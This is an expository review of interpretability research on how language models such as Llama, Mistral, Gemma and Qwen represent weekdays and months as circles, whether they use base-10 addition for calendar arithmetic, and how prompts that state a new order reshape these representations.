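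The distinction between peaks and readable remainders is harder to apply to weekdays. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, a hundred share each last digit, and their vectors can be scattered. A set of seven weekday embeddings has only one Monday, so there is no scatter within a group. Inside a transformer, a day's vector varies with context, so the distinction becomes meaningful again. Llama 3.1 8B passes this harder test, since Gupta and colleagues could always identify the day at its own token from layer 2 onwards.

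Word frequency is also a less likely cause of the weekday circle, because it gives each day a single value, which would place the days on a line. The circle probably doesn't come from ordinary numbers either, because they are written in base 10 and 7 doesn't divide evenly into any power of 10. In seven of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, probes for the remainder after division by 7 performed at or near chance. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, which scored 84.

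Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment for calendars, training language models from scratch and varying the text and the sums separately. Fu and colleagues suggest extending their approach to weekdays and months. Training a small network only on calendar sums would add little, because the names would be arbitrary labels and "January plus three months" is the same problem as 0 + 3 modulo 12. The effect of text has been studied more. Prieto and colleagues found a month circle in small networks trained on WikiText without any calendar sums.

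The closest experiment gave an already trained language model further training on calendar arithmetic. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with intervals of up to 95 months. The model got every question right when the sum of the starting month's number and the interval was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall. They then trained a small set of extra weights on the questions with sums up to 24, which raised overall accuracy to 71.9%.

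The training mainly strengthened patterns the model already used for ordinary numbers. At layer 18, the fit between the model's vectors and ideal circles (measured by *R*², where 1 is perfect) improved by an average of 0.23 for periods linked to base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10, but by only about 0.04 for other periods. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama handles calendar questions with base-10 addition.

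The result is evidence that training on calendar sums doesn't automatically create a twelve-month circle. But Todd and colleagues started with a model that already had one and could already add, so there was little need for another. Their probes also came from ordinary addition and examined the last token of the question, so they don't show whether the circle at the month token changed.

A cleaner test would train language models from scratch on text about an invented seven-day week, in which the days co-occur in one circular order and the sums follow another. Sums work equally well with any of the three harmonics, so three of the 360 possible circular orders suit them, and the co-occurrence order would have to be one of the other 357. If the model's circle followed the co-occurrence order, co-occurrence would be the stronger influence. If it followed one of the three orders that suit the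 sums, calculation would be the stronger influence.

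## Do models use the circle to do calendar arithmetic?

Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the month circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to make 14, using the same neurons as for other sums, and then converts 14 into a month. August's position on the circle can supply the starting point of the sum. Small networks trained on wrap-around addition do rotate points around a circle, and a large language model could do the same with months, starting at August and turning halfway round to February.

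### The questions and the scores

Engels and colleagues gave three models unfinished sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short introduction ("Let's do some calendar math"). The intervals ran from one to seven days and from one to twelve months, giving 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions. The team took the highest-scoring day or month name as the model's answer, even if another word scored higher.

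| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Guessing, on average | 7 of 49 (14%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but its calendar arithmetic is about as accurate as guessing, which would get 8 or more weekday problems right about 40% of the time.

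Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. Turning slightly too little around a circle would produce this pattern, but so would counting the starting day or month as the first step. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday. When the starting day was Friday, it was right only if the answer was Tuesday. That looks more like a preference for certain words than a rotation that stops in the wrong place.

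Both models failed when given the same sums as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so how they handle weekdays and months doesn't come from a general ability to take remainders.

### Changing only the position on the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues followed these steps at each layer:

1. Fit a circular probe to the top five principal components of the vectors at the weekday token, using all 49 questions.
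2. Pick a different day and take its ideal point on the circle, **z**.
3. Build a new vector that has **z** as its position on the circle and the average of all the questions everywhere else.
4. Put this vector into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the scores of the old and new answers.

The new vector is

**x**′ = **x̄** + WᵀP⁺(**z** − PW**x̄**),

where **x̄** is the average vector, W extracts the five components and P is the probe. P⁺ (the pseudoinverse of P) and Wᵀ convert a change on the circle back into a change in the full vector. Each weekday question had six possible replacements and each month question had eleven, so the team ran 294 tests on weekdays and 1,584 on months.

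In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. It usually had more effect than replacing only the five principal components, probably because the rest of the vector still encoded the original day. The effect was clearest for weekdays and faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the question and the model stops using the weekday token.

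The circle that the team had found with a sparse autoencoder, without using any calendar questions, worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing the position on that circle typically made the new answer about 7 times as likely as the old one, compared with 13 times for a circle fitted to the questions themselves. When the team used each circle in layer 6 without refitting it, the autoencoder's circle still made the new answer about 10 times as likely, while the fitted circle made the two answers equally likely. This suggests that the autoencoder's circle is closer to what the model uses.

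Engels and colleagues also moved the point to places that no real day occupies, trying 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, they found that the angle determined which day the model used as its starting point.

These results are good evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can read the starting day from its position on the circle, but they don't show how the models add the interval. A model that converted Friday's position into the number 5 and then added 2 would also pass all of these tests.

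The team found a second circle, made up of the answers, at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral. It wasn't visible in the top principal components, because the starting day and the interval also affect the vector there. The team used regression to estimate and subtract their separate contributions, and PCA on the remainder showed a clear circle. They suggested that the model might be using the clock or pizza method, as small networks do. But the answers are weekdays, so a model that represents weekdays in a circle could produce this pattern whatever method it used to calculate them.

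### Two routes from August to February

The two methods give the same answer but pass through different intermediate steps. For rotation, put December at 0 degrees and move 30 degrees for each month, so that January is at 30 and August at 240. Six months is half a turn, or 180 degrees:

240 + 180 = 420 degrees, and 420 − 360 = 60 degrees, which is February.

For addition, number the months from January = 1:

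8 + 6 = 14, and 14 − 12 = 2, which is February.

Comparing questions that end on the same month can distinguish the methods. Two months after January and fourteen months after January are both March. If the model moves around the month circle, both calculations end at the same point, 90 degrees. If the model uses addition, it gets 3 and 15, and has to keep those numbers distinct until it converts them into a month. If a model's vectors separate 3 from 15 partway through the calculation, the model isn't relying on the month circle alone at that stage.

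### Where Llama 3.1 8B combines the month and the interval

Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked the model about months, weekdays and 24-hour clock times, with intervals of up to two full cycles, and also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100.

They began by locating the calculation with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a vector carries a given piece of information. Take two questions, one about six months after October and another about two months after April. If the method has found the part of the vector that holds the starting month, copying that part from the first question into the second should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The experimenter freezes the model and adjusts the choice of directions until such swaps succeed as often as possible. If **h**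 is the vector in the question being changed, **h**′ is the vector in the other question, and the columns of R are the learned directions, the swap is

**h** + R(Rᵀ**h**′ − Rᵀ**h**).

The team used 3,584 pairs of questions to learn the directions and 512 others to test them. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month correctly in 93% of tests and the interval in 98%. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The team could now swap the answer instead, with 85% success for months and 98% for weekdays. A single MLP therefore seems to use the month and the interval to produce something that determines the answer. Weekdays and hours gave the same pattern at the same layer.

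The match was weaker for ordinary addition. The method could swap the result of a sum in 97% of tests, but either of the two numbers being added in only 62% to 64%. The model may already have partly combined the two numbers before layer 18.

If this MLP rotated points around the weekday or month circle, the circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues fitted circular probes at that token and couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the starting day or month was present throughout, but at its own token. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because the probes used the top five principal components, and a similar analysis of top components had missed the answer's circle in Mistral. The evidence from swapping vectors between tasks doesn't have this weakness.

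### From "6+8=" to February

If Llama represents "six months after August" as 14, the 14 from an ordinary sum should work in its place. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=", copied the part of the vector that determines the answer, and inserted it into month questions at layer 18. The model then answered "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of swaps gave the expected answer. For months, swaps succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary month questions. The directions used to pick out the copied part were learned from each task separately, so nothing in the procedure taught the model that 14 means February.

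In the reverse swap, the team copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. More than 60% of swaps from month questions produced the expected number, counting cases where the model added an extra 100 and answered 114. The swaps never made the name of a month more likely. They also preserved the difference between 3 and 15, and between 9 and 21, which a position on the month circle couldn't do because each pair corresponds to a single month.

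Llama sometimes adds correctly but fails to turn the total into a month. For example, it answers "twenty months after October" wrongly, but copying its intermediate result into an addition problem can produce the correct total, 30. This happened in 63% of swaps from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly.

The order of the two steps is clearest for clock times. Swaps in the middle layers transferred the full total, while swaps in later layers transferred the hour after the model had wrapped it around.

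### Twenty-eight neurons and their periods

Each neuron in the layer 18 MLP adds a fixed direction to the vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. Feucht and colleagues scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how much of its direction lies within the part of the vector that determines the answer. A random direction would score about 0.06. For ordinary addition, they kept the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

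The team chose the threshold by eye, so the exact number means little. A better test is to remove these neurons, or keep only these, and see what happens.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only these 28 neurons active in the MLP | These 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
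| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The model performs almost as well when everything in that MLP except the 28 is turned off. Without the 28, it still does better than guessing, so other layers must be able to do some of the arithmetic.

The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", which both add up to 13. All these periods suit numbers written in base 10, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24.

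So Llama does rotate, in a sense, but around number circles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. August is month 8, so it is at 288 degrees, and adding six months rotates it another 216. The total is 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144, the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The circle with period 20 distinguishes 14 from 4, and the circle with period 2 marks the total as even. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right month to the months on either side of it.

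The neurons can combine two inputs because the MLP multiplies. For a vector **h**, the activity of one neuron is

SiLU(**g** · **h**) × (**u** · **h**),

where **g** and **u** are two lists of weights and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In about 17 of the 28, one list responds mainly to the starting point and the other to the interval. The clock method also relies on multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, so this design would suit it.

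To check whether the model depends on these periods, the team trained probes on ordinary addition and used them to set the total in calendar questions. Setting the total to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, weekday or hour. But the team had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the change had little effect on some questions, including "three months after January". The steering results are therefore much weaker evidence than the swaps between tasks.

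Weekdays are also harder to interpret than months, because there is no standard way of numbering them. When the team copied weekday results into sums, the totals were 4 higher than they would be with Monday as 1, so Llama appears to treat Monday as 5. Yet steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, and the team couldn't explain why.

The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, and the following Friday is 16. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, which determine only a number's last digit. Steering to totals from 0 to 6 would therefore look the same as steering to totals from 10 to 16, which correspond to Saturday through Friday. This would remove the apparent conflict, but it wouldn't explain why the model starts at 5.

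### How both studies can be right

Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the starting day or month at the token that names it, while Feucht and colleagues followed the result at the last token. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language account of the Feucht study, describes an "addition module" in layer 18 that is used for both kinds of question.

The studies agree well on the layers where these steps happen. In Mistral, attention copies the starting day to the last token in layers 15 to 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, the interval arrives there at layer 15 and the starting day or month by layer 18, where the MLP adds the two. Engels and colleagues found the answer forming at the last token of Llama 3 8B around layers 20 to 25, and Feucht and colleagues first found a circle at the last token in about the same layers. If Llama 3 8B works the same way, Engels and colleagues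 detected the month in layers that come after both the sum and the conversion.

Their main causal result still holds. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a position on the circle is enough to determine which day or month the rest of the model treats as the question's starting point. Gupta and colleagues' steering at the weekday token suggests that this is also true of Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral also has a circle for the answer. But the claim that these circles are the fundamental unit of computation in the task is too strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the quantity that the model adds is a number with base-10 periods, and the calendar circles come before and after it.

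The base-10 account doesn't explain how models turn August into 8 or 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues leave the second step to later research. The circular patching helps explain the first step, because the models still answered correctly when only a position on the circle identified the month. Later layers must therefore be able to convert that position into whatever form the sum requires.

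Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards. A model might handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" differently. Distance around the circle could also be directly useful for judging which of two dates is closer.

### Why the scores differ between papers

The published scores for similar models don't match, and this affects one of the arguments against rotation. A third set of scores, from Haim and McNamee's *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), helps explain the mismatch. They used almost the same wording as Engels and colleagues, but with newer models. The table gives results for intervals of up to one cycle.

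| Model | Wording | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Engels and colleagues | 59% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Haim and McNamee | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Feucht and colleagues | 92% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | Engels and colleagues | 63% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | Haim and McNamee | 59% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Haim and McNamee | 77% | 70% |

The two Mistral rows agree closely. The weekday score rises from 59% to 86% between the two versions of Llama, and the prompts were worded almost identically, so most of that gap probably comes from the models themselves. Prompt format also affected Llama 3.1 8B's scores. It did better on weekdays but worse on months when Feucht and colleagues used a direct question ("What month is six months after August?") instead of an unfinished sentence.

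Other wordings affect scores even more. When Feucht and colleagues told Llama that today is a certain day and a deadline is some days away, its weekday score fell to 41%. When they asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, its month score fell to 19%. Longer intervals also make the task harder. The month score was 65% with intervals of up to 24 months, while Todd and colleagues got 36% from the same model with intervals of up to 95 months. Scoring rules can also affect the results. Engels and colleagues, like Haim and McNamee, considered only the names of days or months as possible answers, which can raise a score but never lower it.

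This weakens Feucht and colleagues' argument from wrap-around errors. Llama 3.1 8B got every month question right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only about two thirds of the 78 questions with intervals of up to twelve months that ran past December. Rotation shouldn't cause these errors, because on a circle the step from December to January is like any other. But with the other wording, Llama 3 8B answered 77 of the same 78 questions correctly. These models evidently don't always struggle at the end of the year, and a model that adds and converts can also be nearly perfect. The swaps between sums and months establish the base-10 account, while the errors are only consistent with it.

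GPT-2 was also tested with only one wording for each kind of question. It might do somewhat better with another, but it scored at the level of guessing, so it would have to improve a lot to succeed.

### Do other model families add in base 10?

Nobody appears to have repeated the swaps between sums and calendar questions in a model from another family. The closest evidence on calendar questions comes from Haim and McNamee, who changed the starting month, the interval or the answer at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In all three, changing the month or the interval worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked in the last third. The switch came at nearly the same depth for months, weekdays and hours. We would expect this if each model has a single mechanism for all three tasks, but a mechanism that rotates could also switch at these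 depths.

Research on ordinary addition shows that models outside the Llama family also have the components needed for the clock method. Fu and colleagues found number features with periods 2, 5 and 10 in nearly every model they examined. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B arrange numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line. They propose that these models add with the clock method.

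Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the same three models on addition and multiplication and found that it is easy to attribute such shapes to the wrong quantity. For each quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, they removed the directions belonging to related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger or weaker. By this test, the shape belonged to the quantity being examined in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and came from a related quantity in the rest. Shapes of both kinds affected the output about equally often, so a successful intervention on a circle isn't enough to show which quantity the circle belongs to. This matters for calendar questions, which the study didn't include, because the starting month, the interval, the total and the final month are closely related.

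At least one mechanism that a model shares across tasks also recurs in another model family. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that track how much of a target length remains. The model uses them to write sentences with a set number of words, end DNA sequences and format tables. Their vectors lie on curves arranged like those that Gurnee, Ameisen and others found earlier in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used them to break lines of text. Base-10 addition for calendar questions could also recur across families, but the countdown result alone doesn't make that likely because the two mechanisms are too different.

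Mistral 7B would be the best model to test next, because the evidence for circles at both the starting day and the answer is strongest there. If it adds in base 10, copying its result for "6+8=" into a month question should make it answer "February", and its vectors should distinguish 3 from 15 before the answer's circle appears. If it rotates around the month circle instead, copying a calendar result into a sum should not produce 14 at any layer.

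## Can a prompt replace the learned circle with another shape?

A prompt can tell a model that Wednesday comes right after Sunday. If the model's weekday vectors rearrange to fit the new order, two models could share a shape because researchers gave them the same prompt, and the similarity would be poor evidence about their training. The text-statistics and task-use explanations are both about training, so it matters how much of the circle depends on the prompt.

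In large models, a prompt that states an order for the days can produce a new arrangement of them in the representations at the end of the prompt, but the usual circle remains at the token that names the day.

### Examples of a shuffled week

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested the learned order of the weekdays against a new one. They placed the seven days around a circle in a shuffled order and filled a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of days that were neighbours on that circle. The prompt never stated the order, so the model had to infer it from the pairs. The team then averaged the layer 21 vectors at each day's token and applied PCA.

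The first two components still showed the usual circle of weekdays, and the new circle appeared in the third and fourth. The model first predicted each day's usual neighbours, but after enough pairs it mostly predicted the new ones. The largest pattern in the vectors therefore didn't determine the model's answers.

The new order linked only days that are not neighbours in the usual week. The second and third harmonics of the usual circle already put such days side by side, so part of the new circle could have been there before the model processed any pairs. But Park and colleagues found that linked days moved closer together in the third and fourth components as the prompt grew longer, so the examples had an effect. With unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand", which have no learned order, the new shape appeared in the first two components.

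Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that simple copying may explain both the answers and the shape. Arditi repeated the experiment with unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and switched off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. One kind of head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Switching off 32 of these cut the probability of a valid next word from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained in the vectors. Another kind copies information from the previous token. Switching off 32 of those cut the probability to 30% and broke up the grid.

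Heads of the second kind blend each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in these prompts is always a neighbour. Arditi showed that one round of blending turns random vectors into a grid. The same process would arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. Suppose that the seven days start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that each day's vector gains the average of its two neighbours' vectors. The dot products become 1.5 for a day with itself, 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. The matrix of these dot products is circulant, with eigenvalues of 2.64, 0.60 and 0.01 for the three harmonics. The plain circle, which is the first harmonic, then holds 81% of the variation, even though the model's only information about the order is which days the prompt put together.

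Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, doubt that copying is the full explanation. They mixed sequences from a grid and a circle that used the same 16 words, and Llama's vectors showed both shapes, in different principal components. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are at right angles by construction, so a blend could also appear as two separate shapes. Their patching experiment has a similar weakness. The transplanted vector made the model favour links that were absent from its prompt, but that vector came from a prompt built on those links.

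### A redefined calendar

Models use a structure better when the prompt states it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models a sequence of words from a walk over a grid, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two squares down". The models' vectors reflected the grid, but on a four-by-four grid the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of giving the walk, some models exceeded 75%.

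David and Fomin told the model that the calendar had been redefined and the normal order did not apply, then listed the days in a scrambled order, with the last leading back to the first. They followed this with a question, such as which day comes two steps after Monday. They used six wordings and intervals of one to six steps, for a total of 36 questions per day. For each day, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged it over all 36 questions.

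They did this with ten scrambled orders per concept in eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For seven of these models, the table gives the average RSA score against the new order and against the usual one.

| Model | Days, new order | Days, usual order | Months, new order | Months, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
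| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

For clock hours, Gemma-4 31B scored 0.82 against the new order and −0.05 against the usual one. If no trace of the usual order remained, the score against it should be near zero, because a random order has no correlation with it on average. For days, the new order's score of 0.87 is close to the highest possible score of 0.94. When the prompt stated the usual order instead, the scores were 0.87 for the usual order and −0.10 for the scrambled one.

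The new arrangement appears even when the prompt doesn't ask a question about the calendar. When the prompt gave the new order and then only mentioned a day or put one in a short story, the new order scored higher than the usual one by about 0.5 in Gemma-4 31B and 0.4 in Qwen-3.5 27B.

The smaller models vary more. Qwen-3.5 9B kept the usual order for days but adopted the new one for months. Llama 3.1 8B formed no new arrangement, scoring 0.08. Larger models generally did better within each family, but the smallest Gemma did much better on days than Qwen-3.5 9B, so size isn't the only cause, and the same prompt can produce different shapes in different families.

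It is also doubtful that Qwen's new arrangement is a circle. The 27B model's scores of 0.67 for days and 0.71 for months are barely above the 0.62 and 0.68 that a straight line would get. David and Fomin checked this by dividing the distance between the last and first days on the list by the typical distance between neighbours, which gives about 1 for a closed circle. With three scrambled orders, the ratio in Gemma-4 31B was 1.09 when the prompt included a statement that the last day leads to the first, and 2.09 without it. In Qwen the ratios were 1.36 and 1.96, and even with the statement a line fitted slightly better than a circle.

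### Weekdays arranged as a tree

The same team arranged the seven days in a family tree, in which one day had two children and each of those had two of its own. This is a stronger test than a new order, because no reordering of a circle can produce a tree. They compared three stated structures, using neutral questions and ten random assignments of the days.

| Stated structure | Score, Gemma-4 31B | Score, Qwen-3.5 27B | Effective dimension, Gemma-4 31B | Effective dimension, Qwen-3.5 27B |
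|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Line | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Tree | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The scores for the circle and the line both measure how closely the days match a circle. The score for the tree measures whether days at the same depth are close together.

The change in effective dimension is good evidence that the prompt altered the shape and not only the labels. But the depth score doesn't measure which child belongs to which parent. It sorts the days into three groups (the top day, the two in the middle and the four at the bottom), so a line with the top day at one end would also get a perfect score. David and Fomin found that in a tree of ordinary nouns, parents and their children were the pairs farthest apart, though in a real tree they are only one link apart. They don't claim that the model reproduces the whole tree, and "layers" describes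 the result better than "tree".

### Following the order without the circle

David and Fomin tested whether models use the new order by replacing the vector at the token that names the day. For example, they replaced Monday's vector with Friday's from a prompt that stated the same calendar, then checked whether the model named the day after Friday in that calendar. In Gemma-4 31B, swaps in the middle layers worked for all 42 pairs of days in both scrambled orders they tried. In a prompt with the usual order, the same swaps gave the usual next day every time. A random vector of the same length gave the expected answer 14% of the time, which is chance.

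The model's answer depends on the day's vector and on the order in the prompt. It may not depend on the new circle, because David and Fomin swapped vectors at the day's token but found the new circle at the end of the prompt. A model that looked for Friday in the list and copied the next entry would pass the same test. David and Fomin acknowledge that they haven't identified which direction in the vector produces the effect.

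Qwen-3.5 9B shows that a model can follow a new weekday order without arranging the days that way, at least at the layer the team examined. At its most responsive layer, 89% of the swaps gave the next day in the new order, but its vectors at the end of the prompt scored only 0.10 against that order.

The models' accuracy on longer intervals is also evidence against the idea that they rotate around the new circle. Gemma-4 31B and Qwen-3.5 27B were always right when the interval was one step, but across intervals of one to six steps their accuracy was 57% and 44%. A model that rotated around the circle could move five steps in a single rotation, just as it could move one. Both models were almost perfect when they wrote out each step, which suggests that they follow the list one entry at a time. In the usual week, they answered longer intervals nearly perfectly without writing anything out.

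Networks can work with symbols that have no fixed arrangement. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems in which each symbol's meaning changed from one prompt to the next. The transformers learned to copy earlier answers and to apply general rules, such as recognising the element that leaves others unchanged.

### The day's own token keeps the usual order

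David and Fomin also tracked Gemma-4 31B's vectors from the day's name to the end of the question. At the day's token, the vectors still had the usual order, even though the prompt had already given the new calendar. The new order replaced the usual one only towards the end of the question.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Park and colleagues, who took their vectors from the day tokens and found that the usual circle dominated. David and Fomin attribute the difference partly to their own use of a stated rule instead of examples, but the choice of token may matter more. The usual circle at the day's token also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the preceding words in web text moved all seven days together without rearranging them. Context can still improve a day's or month's vector, for example by showing that "May" is a month.

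David and Fomin conclude that a capable model computes the shape it uses from the context, and that the shape isn't a fixed property of the model. The first claim must be right for a scrambled week, since no training text contains that order. The second is too strong, because the learned circle is still present at the day's token, even in a prompt that contradicts it. The model could be using that circle to identify the day and then taking the order from the prompt. The patching results fit this account equally well, and David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new shape from nothing or rearranges an old one.

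The new shape might be an arrangement of positions in the prompt's list rather than of days. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts about who eats what, then examined the vector at the last token of a question about one of the facts. That vector mainly recorded the fact's place in the list, whichever name the question contained. Zhou calculated the average difference between the vectors for questions about two places, such as the first and second facts, and added it to the vector at the last token of a new prompt with four different facts. The model then answered from the other place on the new list 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random vectors almost never produced this change.

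A numbered list of days also gives each day a position, so the new circle could represent the seven positions in the list. That would explain why the days' own vectors don't change. It can't be the full explanation, because Gemma brings the two ends of the list together when told in the prompt that they join, and because the layers of the noun tree remained when the team shuffled the statements. A better test would give each day a number but list the days in random order. If the vectors were still arranged by number, neither list position nor blending with neighbouring words could explain it.

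Testing only ten of the 360 possible weekday circles is a lesser problem, because in both large models all ten scrambles fitted their prompts better than at least 99% of shuffled labellings did. The new order is therefore very unlikely to have appeared by chance. The patching test used only two scrambles, and the finding about the day's token comes from one model, so those results need repeating more than the scores do.

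### What the prompt does to comparisons between models

The prompt can change which of two models looks more circular. Qwen-3.5 27B fits a circle better than Gemma-4 31B at the day's token when the prompt states no order. At the end of a prompt with a scrambled order and a calendar question, Gemma scores 0.87 and Qwen 0.67. With neutral questions, Gemma scores 0.72 and Qwen 0.71.

A prompt can also produce a match between models that does not come from a shared calendar. David and Fomin's prompt gave a circular order for nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", and Gemma-4 31B represented them in a closed loop. If a second model did the same, the two would have matching circles even though the order does not appear in ordinary text.

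How well a language model's vectors match those of an image or sound model also depends on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked Qwen3 32B to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, then let it continue writing. Its vectors, averaged over the new text, matched an image model's better after "see" and a sound model's better after "hear". Without the new text, the cue slightly reduced the match, so the improvement came from what the model wrote about each caption.

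For weekdays, the safest comparison uses the day's own token in sentences that name only one day and state no order. Gupta and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and all three models represented the days in calendar order. That order must have come from training, because the prompts contained no list to copy and no neighbouring days to blend.
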